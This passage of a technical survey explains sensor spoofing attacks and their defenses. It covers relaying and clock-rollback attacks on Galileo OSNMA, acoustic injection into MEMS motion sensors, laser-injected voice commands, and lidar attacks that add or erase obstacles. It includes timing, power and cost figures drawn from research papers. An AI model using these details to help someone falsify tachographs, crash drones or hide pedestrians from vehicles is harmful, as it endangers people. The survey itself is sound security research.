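In the block after that, the satellite publishes K. The receiver has stored the message and the tag, so it can then compute the tag itself and accept the message if the two tags match. An attacker who forges a message before K is public has to guess the tag, with a chance of about one in a trillion (1 in 2⁴⁰) of being right.

The receiver also has to check that K came from Galileo. Each key is the hash of the one published after it:

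Kᵢ = H(Kᵢ₊₁),

where H is a function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Galileo generated this chain from the far end and publishes it in the opposite order, beginning from a digitally signed root key K₀. A receiver that has verified K₀ can check K₅ by hashing it five times and comparing the result with K₀. Someone who has K₅ cannot calculate K₆, because that would mean reversing H.

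Once K is public, though, anyone can compute a valid tag for any message. A forger could wait for K, then send a false message with a valid tag and an old timestamp. The receiver therefore needs a separate clock, accurate enough to show that K was still secret when the message and its tag arrived. For standard tags, the clock must be correct to within 30 seconds. Another type of tag, whose key is released five minutes later, allows an error of up to 330 seconds.

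Waiting for tags and keys also delays the first authenticated position. A basic receiver needs 90 to 119 seconds, depending on when in a block it starts. Galan and colleagues cut the average to about 69 seconds under an open sky by combining data from several blocks and satellites.

The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) reports that since December 2025 every newly registered truck and bus in the EU must have a tachograph (a device that records driving hours) with OSNMA. Romania requires Galileo-authenticated positioning in new patrol vessels. The Centre also states that the service does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming. According to RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026), Finnish researchers found that strong jamming can degrade the authentication.

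### Relaying genuine signals

In a relay, an attacker receives genuine signals at one place and passes them on to a receiver somewhere else. Suppose the attacker's antenna is at position a, and the signals reach the victim a time d after they reached that antenna. Leaving out noise, the victim's pseudorange for satellite *i* is

ρᵢ = |a − sᵢ| + c(b + d),

where the satellite's position sᵢ, the speed of light c and the victim's clock error b are as before. These are exactly the equations of a receiver that is located at a and whose clock runs ahead by b + d. The victim therefore reports the antenna's position as its own. It also corrects its clock by d too much, so the time it reports is late by d.

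If the relay takes 0.2 seconds, the reported time is 0.2 seconds late, well within OSNMA's 30-second limit. Every tag verifies because the satellites did send those messages.

A relay of this kind can place the victim only where the attacker has an antenna. To make the victim report some other position T, the attacker has to separate the satellites' signals and delay each one by its own amount:

Δᵢ = (|T − sᵢ| − |a − sᵢ|)/c + k.

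The constant k is the same for every satellite. The attacker needs it because a relay cannot send a signal before receiving it, and without k, the signal from any satellite closer to T than to a would need a negative delay. For a shift of 30 meters east, for example, setting k to 0.1 microseconds makes the delays 0 for a satellite low in the east, 0.1 microseconds for one overhead and 0.2 microseconds for one low in the west. The victim's calculated position moves 30 meters east, and k becomes an error in the victim's clock.

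Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptography Is Not Enough*, built a system that does this in real time. Each satellite's ranging code, the fixed pattern a receiver uses to time the signal, is public. The equipment could therefore pick out each satellite, read each data bit as it arrived, and put it unchanged into new signals with the chosen delays. This took less than 24 milliseconds, under a thousandth of the time error OSNMA tolerates.

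The team tested a commercial u-blox M8N receiver and the software receiver GNSS-SDR. Both reported false positions, the farthest almost 4,000 kilometers from the true one. In another test, the victim appeared to move at about walking speed along a 2.43-kilometer path around a reservoir several kilometers away. The attack's reach depends on which satellites are above the horizon at both the true and the false position. An attacker on the east coast of the United States had at least seven satellites in common with locations across North America. The team calculated that two receiving stations near the equator, connected to the spoofer by a network, would cover most of the world.

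Neither victim checked OSNMA, which was still in its test phase, and most of the experiments used GPS signals. The team instead compared a block of 300 data bits before and after the attack and found them identical. This evidence is indirect but persuasive, because OSNMA checks only the bits and their approximate time, and the attack leaves the bits unchanged and adds very little delay. The attack assumes a transmitter within radio range that can overpower the satellites' signals, and a victim that does not check the signal's physical properties.

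Someone who controls the receiver, such as a truck driver who wants to falsify a tachograph's record, can easily overpower the satellite signals. Motallebighomi and colleagues cite earlier research on "self-spoofing", in which the owner of the equipment is the attacker. That research found that message authentication gives no assurance about distance in this case either.

### Setting the clock back

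A newer attack goes after the receiver's separate clock. In practice a receiver compares its local time with the time in the Galileo signal and proceeds if

|t_local − t_Galileo| < B,

where B is a limit set by the manufacturer or user. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, point out, this test shows only that the two times agree. An attacker who sets the local clock back by two days can play signals from two days ago and pass.

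Their experiments used receivers that check OSNMA. A Septentrio mosaic-X5 took its local time from public internet time servers, and a u-blox ZED-F9P took it from the computer it was connected to. While its clock was right, the Septentrio rejected replayed signals more than 30 seconds old. After the researchers interfered with its clock, it accepted signals 150 seconds old and showed a difference of only 0.061 seconds between its local time and the signal's time. The u-blox accepted signals more than two days old.

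Setting the clock back also makes forgery possible, because the attacker can use keys that Galileo has already published. Wang and colleagues computed valid tags for invented messages and made the u-blox receiver report four positions of their choice, at dates going back to August 2023. The receiver marked the data as authentic each time, and the heights it reported were within 8 meters of the intended ones. Two programs used together, one to calculate positions and one to check OSNMA, also accepted an hour of signals forged on two Galileo frequencies at once. Comparing the frequencies would have exposed an attacker who forged only one.

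The attack requires a way to change the receiver's clock, such as unauthenticated internet time messages or a time-setting command that anyone can send. It also requires a transmitter close to the victim. At the highest power tested, the forgery worked reliably up to 4 meters away and failed at 7 meters and beyond, although stronger equipment would reach farther. The false time can only be in the past, so someone receiving signed positions live could notice that they are two days old. Anyone reading a stored log months later may have nothing to check the dates against.

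### Encrypting the ranging code

Galileo's next step is to protect the ranging code as well as the data. Its Signal Authentication Service (SAS) encrypts the code of one signal component in the E6 frequency band, so an attacker can no longer generate a copy of that component from public documents.

The receiver does not have the encryption key either, so it checks the signal afterward. *Prototyping Galileo Signal Authentication Service* (Fernandez-Hernandez, Winkel et al., 2026) explains the procedure. A server takes short pieces of the code the satellites will transmit, encrypts each piece again with a future OSNMA key, and publishes the results. The receiver downloads up to a week's worth in advance. At the scheduled moment, it records a few hundredths of a second of the radio signal, then waits for the satellites to publish the OSNMA key. It uses that key to recover the piece of code and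 searches for it in the recording. If the code is there, its position in the recording gives a new measurement of the signal's arrival time. Storing enough pieces to check ten satellites every 30 seconds takes about 150 megabytes a day.

The service is not yet operational. Two satellites have permanently encrypted the signal since December 2025. On September 16, 2026, five satellites encrypted it for two hours, and receivers in Norway and the Netherlands calculated the first positions from the encrypted signals, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026). The Norwegian receiver was at Jammertest, an annual event where the authorities deliberately broadcast jamming and spoofing signals. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* gave the end of 2026 as the target for encrypting the signal on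 nearly all the remaining satellites. Validation and accreditation are due in 2027, before the service is declared operational.

Few outsiders have access to the live signals, so *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator, released in August, that follows the public specifications. In a ten-minute run, the receiver authenticated all 4,050 pieces of code that it had the keys to check. The average match between the expected and recorded code was 0.317 with the right key and 0.004 with a wrong one. Results came an average of 45 seconds after the signal, mostly because the receiver had to wait for the OSNMA key. The receiver never accepted a wrong key, but with added noise it detected between 89 and 95 percent of the pieces, depending on their length. It detected none when the signal was ten times weaker relative to the noise.

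These figures show how well the service recognizes its own signal. Wang and colleagues did not simulate a spoofer or a relay, so their finding of no false acceptances applies only to wrong keys.

SAS makes the attack in *Cryptography Is Not Enough* much harder. That attack used the public ranging codes to separate the satellites' signals and generate new ones, and neither step works directly on the encrypted component. An attacker would have to separate the signals by direction, with high-gain antennas or an antenna array, and delay the raw radio waves. Motallebighomi and colleagues consider this feasible, but it takes much more equipment than their original system, which cost less than $1,500.

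A simple relay is still possible, because an antenna that picks up the whole signal also picks up the encrypted code and can retransmit it intact, though late. *Looking into the Galileo Signal Authentication Service* (Ramírez, Cancela and colleagues) describes a receiver that looks for the encrypted code, compares the distance measured from that code with the distance measured from the ordinary signal, and then compares the resulting positions. A relay that delays both signals equally would pass all three checks. In *Beyond OSNMA*, his slides for a 2026 conference, Fernandez-Hernandez therefore calls the measured distance authentic "under some assumptions".

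SAS also inherits OSNMA's need for a reliable clock. After Galileo publishes a key, anyone can decrypt the matching pieces of code, so an attacker who can set the receiver's clock back could probably forge those pieces too. Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues say that the receiver needs a trusted time accurate to within a few seconds.

### Clocks and signal checks as defenses

A trusted clock can also help detect relays, because every relay makes the reported time late. The signals take at least 3.3 microseconds to travel each kilometer from the relay antenna to the victim. A relay can therefore shift the reported position by a few hundred kilometers undetected if the clock is accurate to a millisecond, but only by a few hundred meters if it is accurate to a microsecond. Attackers have tried to get around this limit by guessing each data symbol from its beginning and transmitting it early,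 but wrong guesses corrupt the data and can make the OSNMA check fail.

Few receivers have clocks that accurate. A clock that gains or loses one second a day stays within OSNMA's 30-second limit for a month after someone sets it correctly, but it could expose the 24-millisecond delay in the 2022 attack for only about 35 minutes. Internet time typically has errors of up to a few hundred milliseconds, so it would not reliably expose that delay.

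Protecting the clock is more practical against old signals. Wang and colleagues, who studied clock attacks, recommend using authenticated internet time, restricting access to time-setting commands, and refusing large backward jumps in time. If the receiver has no trustworthy source of time, it should stop reporting its data as authenticated. Wang and colleagues' baseline test supports this advice because the Septentrio receiver rejected the old signals until someone changed its clock.

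Other defenses examine the radio signal itself. A sudden rise in power can reveal a spoofer, though an attacker can raise the power gradually. A receiver with several antennas can detect that a single transmitter's counterfeits all come from one direction, whereas genuine signals come from all over the sky. A receiver can also search for a weaker, earlier copy of each signal, which would be the genuine one, but an attacker can mask that copy with noise.

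There is less evidence for these checks than for clocks. Motallebighomi and colleagues discussed them but did not test them against their attack. Ramírez and colleagues used a receiver that can search for leftover genuine signals and for signs of replay. However, their June 2025 trial involved one encrypted satellite and no attacker, and they left the search for the earliest copy to future work. ESA's announcement of the Jammertest result gives no detection rates.

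Motallebighomi and colleagues trace the problem to one-way ranging, in which the receiver only listens and cannot tell how long a signal has been traveling. They suggest two-way ranging instead, in which a device must answer a challenge and its reply time puts an upper limit on its distance.

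## Sound and laser light that deceive microphones and motion sensors

A truck's deceleration can't be authenticated the way a satellite's broadcast can. Motion sensors and microphones respond to anything that moves their parts. Researchers have used sound to make motion sensors register movements that never happened, and ultrasound and laser light to make microphones register words that nobody spoke.

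### How sound imitates motion

When a MEMS accelerometer speeds up or slows down, the tiny mass inside it lags behind until the springs that hold it pull it along. The force needed to accelerate a mass m is ma, and a spring of stiffness k stretched by a distance d pulls with a force kd, so the acceleration is

a = kd/m.

The sensor measures d electrically, through the changing capacitance between the mass and a fixed plate. The same k and m also determine the resonant frequency f, at which the mass swings most easily:

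f = (1/2π)√(k/m), which gives d = a/(2πf)².

In a sensor with a resonant frequency of 5,000 Hz, an acceleration equal to that of gravity (1 g) moves the mass only about 10 nanometers.

Sound is a rapid alternation of pressure, so it pushes the mass back and forth. At most frequencies the mass hardly moves. At the resonant frequency each push arrives in step with the swing, as when someone pushes a child on a playground swing, and the movement builds up. In 2017 Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT*, checked how this combines with real motion by shaking an accelerometer 70 times a second while playing a tone at its resonant frequency. The two effects simply added up. If s(t) is the true acceleration, the transducer's signal is

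s(t) + A cos(2πFt + φ),

where F is the frequency of the tone, φ is its phase, and A is the strength of the sensor's response to it.

A gyroscope measures rotation using a mass that its electronics keep vibrating. When the sensor turns at a rate ω, the Coriolis effect gives the mass, moving at speed v, a sideways acceleration of 2ωv. The gyroscope measures the sideways movement and calculates ω from it. A tone that pushes the mass sideways at its resonant frequency therefore registers as rotation.

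Most accelerometers resonate at a few thousand hertz, a pitch people can hear. Manufacturers usually design gyroscopes to resonate above 20,000 Hz, beyond human hearing. This keeps everyday noise from disturbing them, but it also means people nearby can't hear an attack.

### Making a drone fall

*Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (Son, Shin and colleagues, 2015) tested 15 gyroscope models from four manufacturers with a speaker 10 centimeters away. Seven resonated, and the readings of a motionless gyroscope fluctuated up to 31 times as much as in silence. The other eight may not be immune. Data sheets for five of them listed resonant frequencies that the test missed, perhaps because its frequency steps were too large.

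The team then built two drones with gyroscopes from the vulnerable group and attached a small speaker to each, 10 centimeters above the sensor. One drone dropped as soon as the tone began and crashed in all 20 trials. Its flight software compared the measured rotation with the pilot's commands and adjusted the rotors to remove the difference. It did not check whether the measurements were plausible, so the rotor commands jumped between their highest and lowest values. When the sound stopped, the drone could climb again.

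The other drone kept flying normally, at least when attacked with that speaker. Its gyroscope resonated only around the vertical axis, and the drone also had a magnetometer to measure its heading.

### From a disturbed reading to a chosen one

The attack on the drone made the sensor's output fluctuate violently but did not let the attacker control the values. This was a denial of service, which makes the output useless. In spoofing, the attacker chooses the false value, and Trippel and colleagues found two ways to do this with accelerometers. They tested two samples each of 20 models from five manufacturers. Both samples of a model always behaved alike, so an attacker can learn about a target by studying another unit of the same model.

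In 15 models (75 percent), the filter failed to remove the tone before it reached the ADC. The team adjusted the tone so that aliasing turned it into a constant. When the ADC samples every wave at the same point, the false part of the reading is

A cos φ,

where φ is now the point in the wave at which the samples fall. An attacker cannot see this point directly, and it drifts when the ADC's timing is irregular. Control lasted only one or two seconds on the digital sensors, which sampled irregularly, and up to 30 seconds on some analog sensors connected to a more precise ADC.

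In 13 models (65 percent), the vibration was strong enough to cause one-sided clipping in the amplifier, which produces an offset that even a good filter lets through. The ADC's timing no longer mattered, and the team could control the offset by changing the loudness of the tone for as long as it played. They demonstrated this by making the readings of motionless sensors trace the word WALNUT. In the truck from the earlier example, the device would sign readings with a false offset of half a g, which would look like emergency braking.

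Seventeen of the 20 models had at least one of the two weaknesses. The three that showed no response were all automotive sensors from one manufacturer. Most of the unaffected sensors were larger than the others, which suggests that miniaturization contributes to the problem.

An attacker can fool some products without any control over the values their sensors report. Trippel and colleagues played a tone at a Fitbit fitness tracker for about 40 minutes, and it counted 2,100 steps, worth 21 points on a website that rewards exercise. They also tested a phone app that controls a toy car by the phone's tilt. They drove the car forward and backward by playing a specially made music file through the phone's own speaker while the phone stood still.

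Most of these tests used bare sensors on a laboratory bench, whose readings the researchers could see directly. Tu, Lin and colleagues tested finished products in *Injected and Delivered* (2018) and found that small timing errors make a constant false reading hard to maintain. The tone has to stay at an exact multiple of the sampling rate, so any drift in that rate is multiplied by the same factor. For a 20,000 Hz tone and 200 samples a second, the multiple is 100, so a drift of 0.01 samples a second makes a constant false reading oscillate once a second. In a gyroscope, the oscillation adds up to no net rotation because the false turns to the left and right cancel out.

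Tu and colleagues found two ways around this. The first makes the sound loud only during swings in the desired direction, so a false rotation rate that peaks at A averages A/π. The second changes the pitch slightly at the right moments so that the unwanted half of each swing also turns in the desired direction, which doubles the average to 2A/π. With the first method, a motionless iPhone 5 registered 1,008 degrees of rotation, nearly three full turns, in about 25 seconds.

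Of the 25 devices they tested, 23 responded to sound and 17 (68 percent) could be steered in a chosen direction. Four others could only be disrupted, and two responded so weakly that they allowed only very limited control. The steerable devices included virtual reality equipment, camera stabilizers and all six smartphones, one of them an iPhone 5S, which Son and colleagues had expected to be safe because of its compact casing.

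The results for self-balancing scooters need more caution. The team controlled the direction and speed of the motor on two of them, but with the wheels off the ground and no rider. A rider leaning to balance also changes the readings, which could disrupt the attack. Before the attack could begin, the operator had to watch how each device reacted and adjust the sound by hand, which usually took 10 to 60 seconds.

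### Voice commands that nobody hears

A microphone also contains a moving part, a thin diaphragm that bends with the pressure of sound. An attacker could give it a false command by playing a recorded voice, but people in the room would hear it.

DolphinAttack, published in 2017, hid a voice command in the changing strength of an ultrasonic tone and relied on the microphone's nonlinearity to recover the speech. Filtering out ultrasound in software would not help, because the false speech is in the same frequencies as real speech by the time it reaches the software.

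According to Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020), in *Light Commands*, DolphinAttack and a similar attack worked only at distances between 2 and 175 centimeters. Raising the power to extend the range makes the hidden command audible in the room, because the attacker's loudspeaker is also nonlinear and recovers the speech itself at high power. Another team reached 7.6 meters by dividing the signal among 61 speakers, each carrying a narrow band of frequencies, before sound leaking from the speakers again limited the range.

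### Laser light that a microphone reports as sound

Light makes no noise and loses little strength over distance. Sugawara and colleagues made a laser beam brighten and dim in step with recorded speech and aimed it at the opening of a MEMS microphone. If m(t) is the speech signal, the brightness of the beam is

I(t) = I₀ + I₁m(t),

where I₀ is the average brightness and I₁ determines how much it varies. The microphone's output followed m(t). This attack does not depend on nonlinearity, because the brightness already changes at the frequencies of speech. A test tone of 1,000 Hz came through without noticeable distortion, and the microphone responded to the light over the whole range of human hearing.

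Two physical effects could explain why a microphone responds to laser light. In the photoacoustic effect, which Alexander Graham Bell discovered in 1880, a material absorbs flickering light and vibrates as it warms and cools. In the photoelectric effect, light generates a current in a semiconductor. In a MEMS microphone, a small chip next to the diaphragm converts the diaphragm's movement into a voltage, and a current caused by light in that chip is indistinguishable from a signal caused by sound.

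To separate the two effects, the team opened a microphone and aimed the laser at one part at a time. Aiming at the chip gave the strongest signal, and less than a tenth of a milliwatt was enough to drive the microphone to its limit. After the team covered the chip with opaque epoxy, light aimed at it no longer produced a signal, but light aimed at the diaphragm still did, so both effects contribute.

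It was unclear how much the laser's effect on the chip and its heating of the microphone each contributed until *How Lasers Exploit Photoacoustic and Photoelectric Phenomena* (Cyr, Sumaria and colleagues, 2025) measured them separately. The study compared eight commercial microphones, using lasers of several wavelengths and a vacuum chamber, which removes the air that a warm diaphragm would otherwise heat. Infrared light acted mainly through the chip, while blue light acted more through heating. An opaque coating on the chip, which some manufacturers already use, is only a partial defense because an attacker can choose the color of the laser.

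Sugawara and colleagues tried the attack on 17 speakers, phones and other devices that take voice commands. They counted an attack as successful only if the device recognized every test command three times in a row. From 30 centimeters away, the power required ranged from 0.5 milliwatts for a Google Home speaker to 60 milliwatts for a Samsung phone. The US limit for consumer laser pointers is 5 milliwatts, but the team bought some labeled 5 milliwatts that emitted up to 200 times as much.

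With a 5-milliwatt laser, two smart speakers responded to commands from 110 meters away. That was the full length of the corridor, so the true limit may be farther. The 2025 survey by Xiao and colleagues gives a maximum of 25 meters for this attack, but the original paper reports 110. At 60 milliwatts, most of the speakers responded at the end of a 50-meter corridor, while three phones and a tablet responded at 5 to 20 meters. The attack also worked between buildings and through closed windows.

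Depending on what the owner had connected to the device, injected commands could open a garage door, unlock a front door, or find and start a car linked to the owner's account. Smart speakers at the time accepted commands in any voice by default. Phones checked the voice, but according to the team's website, Light Commands, they checked only the opening words, such as "OK Google", and not the command that followed.

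### Distance, walls and noise

Xiao and colleagues compared published attacks by range, equipment cost and size, and how much the attacker must know about the sensor. The table combines their assessment with the corrected range for lasers.

| Attack | Longest reported range | What the attacker must know | Main practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound on a microphone | About 20 m | Nothing specific to the sensor | Higher power makes the command audible |
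| Sound on a motion sensor | 7.7 m | The resonant frequency | The sound must be very loud at the sensor |
| Laser on a microphone | At least 110 m | Where the microphone opening is | Steady aim and a clear line of sight |

The figure for motion sensors overstates how far away an attacker can control them. Tu and colleagues list 7.7 meters for one phone and 7.8 meters for a small robot, but these are the greatest distances at which they saw any effect. They could control the sensors only at a third to a half of those distances, or 4 meters at most.

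Loudness sets this limit. Every doubling of the distance lowers the sound level by about 6 decibels:

L(d) = L₁ − 20 log₁₀ d,

where L₁ is the level 1 meter from the source and d is the distance in meters. Son and colleagues found that their drone fell at about 108.5 decibels. By this formula, their small speaker could reach that level only up to 17 centimeters away. A powerful acoustic device that produces 140 decibels at 1 meter could do so at about 37.6 meters, and that number sometimes appears as the range of the attack. But it is a calculation that leaves out absorption by the air, and the team never tried to bring down a drone from that distance. Following a moving drone with a narrow beam of sound would be another obstacle.

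Casings weaken the sound further, though by very different amounts. One accelerometer gave false readings of up to 1.9 g on the bench, up to 2 g inside one Samsung phone and only 0.4 g inside another. Tu and colleagues could influence one electric screwdriver only after removing its outer panel.

A laser needs a straight path to the microphone opening, so a wall, a curtain or turning the device around will stop it, but glass will not. Over long distances the attacker also needs a tripod and a telephoto lens. The owner may notice the spot of light or hear the device reply. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Xiao and colleagues put the equipment for laser attacks on microphones at $1,000 to $5,000, but the prices on the Light Commands website add up to less than $600. Most ultrasound attacks on microphones used equipment that cost less than $1,000. The Light Commands team had seen no sign of anyone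 using its method maliciously.

These obstacles protect a device from strangers but do little against its owner. A trucking firm that wants to falsify its own signed readings can open the casing, look up the sensor model and place a speaker 10 centimeters away, the arrangement that worked in the laboratory. Malicious software can also make a nearby attacker unnecessary. Tu and colleagues wrote an Android app that read the phone's gyroscope without needing permission and played ultrasound through the phone's speaker. The app turned the direction shown in Google Maps by more than a full circle in about half a minute, then turned it back.

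### Fixes

Manufacturers can remove both weaknesses in accelerometers when they design the sensor. An amplifier with a wider range will not clip, and a filter with a lower cutoff will stop the tone before it reaches the ADC. These changes require more space, power or money, or reduce the range of vibrations that the sensor can measure. Stiffer springs would move the resonance further from the frequencies the filter lets through, but they also make the sensor less sensitive. Because d = a/(2πf)², doubling the resonant frequency means the mass moves only a quarter as far.

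For sensors already in use, Trippel and colleagues proposed taking two samples half a wave apart and averaging them. If the true acceleration s hardly changes in that time, the average is

½[(s + A cos θ) + (s + A cos(θ + π))] = s,

where θ is the point in the false wave at which the first sample falls. The false part cancels because the second sample catches the wave at the opposite point. In tests on two accelerometers, this greatly weakened the false signal. It does not work against a clipped signal, because the offset is the same in both samples. It also requires software that controls the moment of sampling, whereas many digital sensors have a built-in ADC that sets its own timing. Tu and colleagues warned that the method could make normal measurements less accurate and suggested varying the sampling rate instead.

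Shielding reduces both types of false reading. Son and colleagues put paper, acrylic, aluminum and foam between the speaker and a gyroscope. All four materials performed about equally well, reducing the disturbance to between 16 and 60 percent of its original size, depending on the axis. Tu and colleagues cite a study in which 12 millimeters of metal-fiber cloth, which is thicker than most phones, removed at least 65 percent of the disturbance. Shielding, new circuits and changes to the sampling rate all require modified hardware, so in *Un-Rocking Drones*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) worked on recovering the true readings of gyroscopes and accelerometers during an attack.

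To defend against laser attacks, a smart speaker could reject any command that only one of its microphones picked up, because a real voice reaches all of them while a single beam reaches only one. A cover that blocks light's straight path to the diaphragm also helps, although an attacker could use a stronger laser. The device could also ask a random question before carrying out a command, which stops an attacker who cannot hear the question.

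Sugawara and colleagues informed Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Ford, Tesla and the microphone supplier Analog Devices, among others, and agreed on a date to make the attack public. The WALNUT team offered to help sensor manufacturers remove the flaws from their designs, according to eeNews Europe's *Easily tricked MEMS are security threat says university*. But better designs protect only new products, because a manufacturer can't redesign the amplifier or diaphragm in a device it has already sold.

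Other MEMS parts may have the same problem. Researchers have used lasers to spoof pressure sensors, and Xiao and colleagues suggest testing whether sound can disturb the MEMS oscillators that some devices use as clocks. If it can, an attacker might alter the timing of a sensor's samples as well as their values.

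## False points and false images in lidar and cameras

Lidars and cameras are designed to detect light, so lasers can spoof them more directly than they can spoof microphones. Researchers have used lasers to add nonexistent obstacles to a self-driving car's lidar data and to erase real pedestrians from it. They have also altered camera images with light, sound and radio waves.

### How a lidar measures distance

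A lidar's infrared pulse travels to an object and back, so the distance to the object is

d = ct/2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the time between the firing and the echo. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means that the object is 30 meters away. The lidar repeats the measurement in many directions and collects the results into a point cloud, a three-dimensional map made up of dots. Software called an object detector then searches the point cloud for cars, pedestrians and other obstacles.

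While the receiver is waiting, any strong enough pulse of the right color can pass for an echo. Suppose a real object is 30 meters away and an attacker wants a false point 10 meters nearer. The false pulse has to reach the lidar

2 × 10 m ÷ c ≈ 67 nanoseconds

before the real echo, or 133 nanoseconds after the lidar fires. An error of one nanosecond moves the false point by 15 centimeters.

To make a false point appear 10 metres closer to the lidar than an object 30 metres away, an attacker standing next to the object has to send a false pulse 67 nanoseconds before the lidar's own pulse arrives. Reacting to the lidar's pulse is too slow. The pulse takes 100 nanoseconds to reach the attacker, and even an instant reply takes another 100 to get back, so it arrives at the same time as the real echo. The attacker therefore has to predict when the lidar will fire. Many older lidars fire at regular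 intervals, so an attacker who detects one pulse can work out when the next ones will come.

### From a few false points to a whole car

The first published attacks relayed a lidar's own pulses back to it from another position. *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors* (Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues, 2015) described laboratory attacks of this kind on an Ibeo LUX 3 lidar with equipment costing less than $60. The false points appeared farther away than the equipment, so an attacker couldn't put an obstacle between themselves and the car, which limits the attack's use on a road. By 2017 other researchers could place points closer than their own equipment by predicting the lidar's pulses, but only about 10 at a time.

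False points affect a self-driving car only if its software takes them for an object. Cao, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), using a Velodyne VLP-16, a widely used older lidar, and Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They reproduced the existing attack and tried various shapes and angles, but Apollo never reported an obstacle. The false points covered only 8 degrees of the lidar's horizontal view, which is too narrow for a car just ahead.

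The team then used optimization to search for arrangements of points that their laser could produce and that Apollo's detector would mistake for an obstacle about 5 meters in front of the car. An ordinary optimization algorithm succeeded only about 30 percent of the time because it often got stuck on arrangements that no small change could improve. Starting the search from many positions raised the rate to about 75 percent. In tests with recorded driving data in Apollo's simulator, one false obstacle made a moving car brake hard, and another kept a car from leaving a traffic light. To use this method, an attacker must know the detector's inner workings.

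Better optics and electronics later made that knowledge unnecessary, at least against the VLP-16. With them, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees. A realistic point cloud of a car just ahead needs only about 2,000 points across 15 degrees, so they could reproduce the whole car. Individual points were off by about 10 centimeters, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimeters from one scan to the next, corresponding to timing errors of roughly 0.7 and 2.3 nanoseconds.

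However, the team could draw a chosen shape on only one of the seven lidars in that test, the VLP-16. They could not do it even on the VLP-32c, a slightly newer model from the same manufacturer. The VLP-32c fires two pulses at once in different directions, and the attacker's beam is wide enough to hit both receivers, so false points always appear in pairs at the same distance. Much of the earlier research had used only the VLP-16, so its results may not apply to other lidars.

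### Removing real objects

Hiding a pedestrian is more dangerous than inventing one, since a car that detects a false obstacle will usually brake. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to hide pedestrians using a routine filter. Lidars and driving software discard points very close to the sensor, where measurements are unreliable. The attacker sends a strong pulse timed to look like an echo from inside this zone. The lidar keeps the strongest return, which is the false one, and the filter then discards it, so neither the real point nor the false one remains.

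The attack worked on a VLP-16 lidar from up to 10 meters away and could clear a 45-degree section of its view. With the lidar on a vehicle moving at 5 kilometers per hour, the team removed 90 percent of an obstacle's points with a success rate of 92.7 percent. The removal leaves a gap, however, and one of the team's proposed checks, based on the horizontal angles of the points, caught every attack in their data and wrongly flagged 0.02 percent of normal cases.

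Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues introduced a spoofing method that does not require predicting the lidar's pulses. Their equipment fires pulses more frequently than the lidar does, so a false pulse arrives during every measurement. Because it arrives at a random moment, the points that belonged to a real object scatter to random distances along the lidar's line of sight. In an outdoor test, five real cars vanished from the output of Apollo's detector for more than 10 seconds.

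Flooding a lidar with pulses is a form of jamming that leaves a conspicuous pattern of random dots in the point cloud. The signature on a log of that point cloud would still verify, but someone reviewing the log would probably notice the dots. A review after a crash would help an investigator but would come too late to protect a pedestrian.

### Timing randomization and pulse coding

Newer lidars have two features that make spoofing harder. Manufacturers developed both to stop lidars on nearby cars from interfering with one another. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues measured how these features affect security in a study of nine lidars, three older and six newer.

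A lidar with timing randomization varies the interval between its pulses, so an attacker can't predict the next one. A prediction that is off by 100 nanoseconds puts the false point off by 15 meters. Researchers simulated spoofing attacks on five object detectors, using the amounts of randomization they had measured in five real lidars. A false car fooled the detectors 80 to 100 percent of the time without randomization, and on average 16 to 34 percent of the time with it.

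The benefit of randomization depended heavily on the data used to train the detector. Randomization reduced the attack's success to 10 percent against the version from Apollo, but a detector trained on the public nuScenes dataset reported the false car every time. That detector would recognize a car from as few as 10 points, which makes it harder to hide a real car from it but easier to make it report a false one.

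Some cars and robots also use lidar to work out their position by matching the point cloud to a map. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack on this function, against a robot traveling a long distance. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) extends the attack to places with different surroundings, but it works only if the attacker knows the lidar's scan pattern. The paper recommends lidars with randomized pulses as an effective defense.

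Randomizing a lidar's timing does much less against flooding, because the attacker doesn't need to predict that timing. In the study of nine lidars, flooding removed about 80 percent of the points in the affected area on a Livox Horizon and 91 percent on an Intel L515, both of which randomize their timing. It removed only 28 points on an Ouster OS1-32, but the researchers had no laser at the wavelength the Ouster uses, so this is little evidence of how well its defenses work.

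Pulse coding is the stronger defense against removal. For each measurement, the lidar sends two pulses separated by a varying gap and accepts only echoes with the same gap. Flooding removed 113 points, about 2 percent, on a Hesai XT32 with this feature.

A flood of pulses can still match the gap by chance. If the lidar tolerates an error of T in the gap, and the false pulses arrive at intervals of A, the chance of a match is roughly

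T/A, up to a maximum of 1.

If the tolerance is one-tenth as long as the interval, the lidar would accept false pulses in about one measurement in ten. Firing more often raises this chance but overheats the attacker's laser, making it too weak to override the real echoes.

*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) described a way to keep the spoofing laser from overheating. The laser fired rapidly only while the lidar was scanning the object being hidden, and cooled down in between. In stationary tests on two lidars with pulse coding, this removed at least 96 percent of the points in the targeted area, compared with at most about 20 percent for continuous flooding.

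A more complicated code would be harder to match, but eye safety limits how much light a lidar may emit. If the lidar sends N pulses per measurement instead of one, each can have only 1/N of the power, which reduces the range to about 1/√N of what it was. Four pulses would roughly halve the distance at which the lidar can detect an obstacle.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, avoid this problem by varying the strength of the two pulses as well as the gap. If the lidar sent a gap g and a strength ratio r, it accepts a pair of echoes with gap g′ and ratio r′ only if

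|g′ − g| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε,

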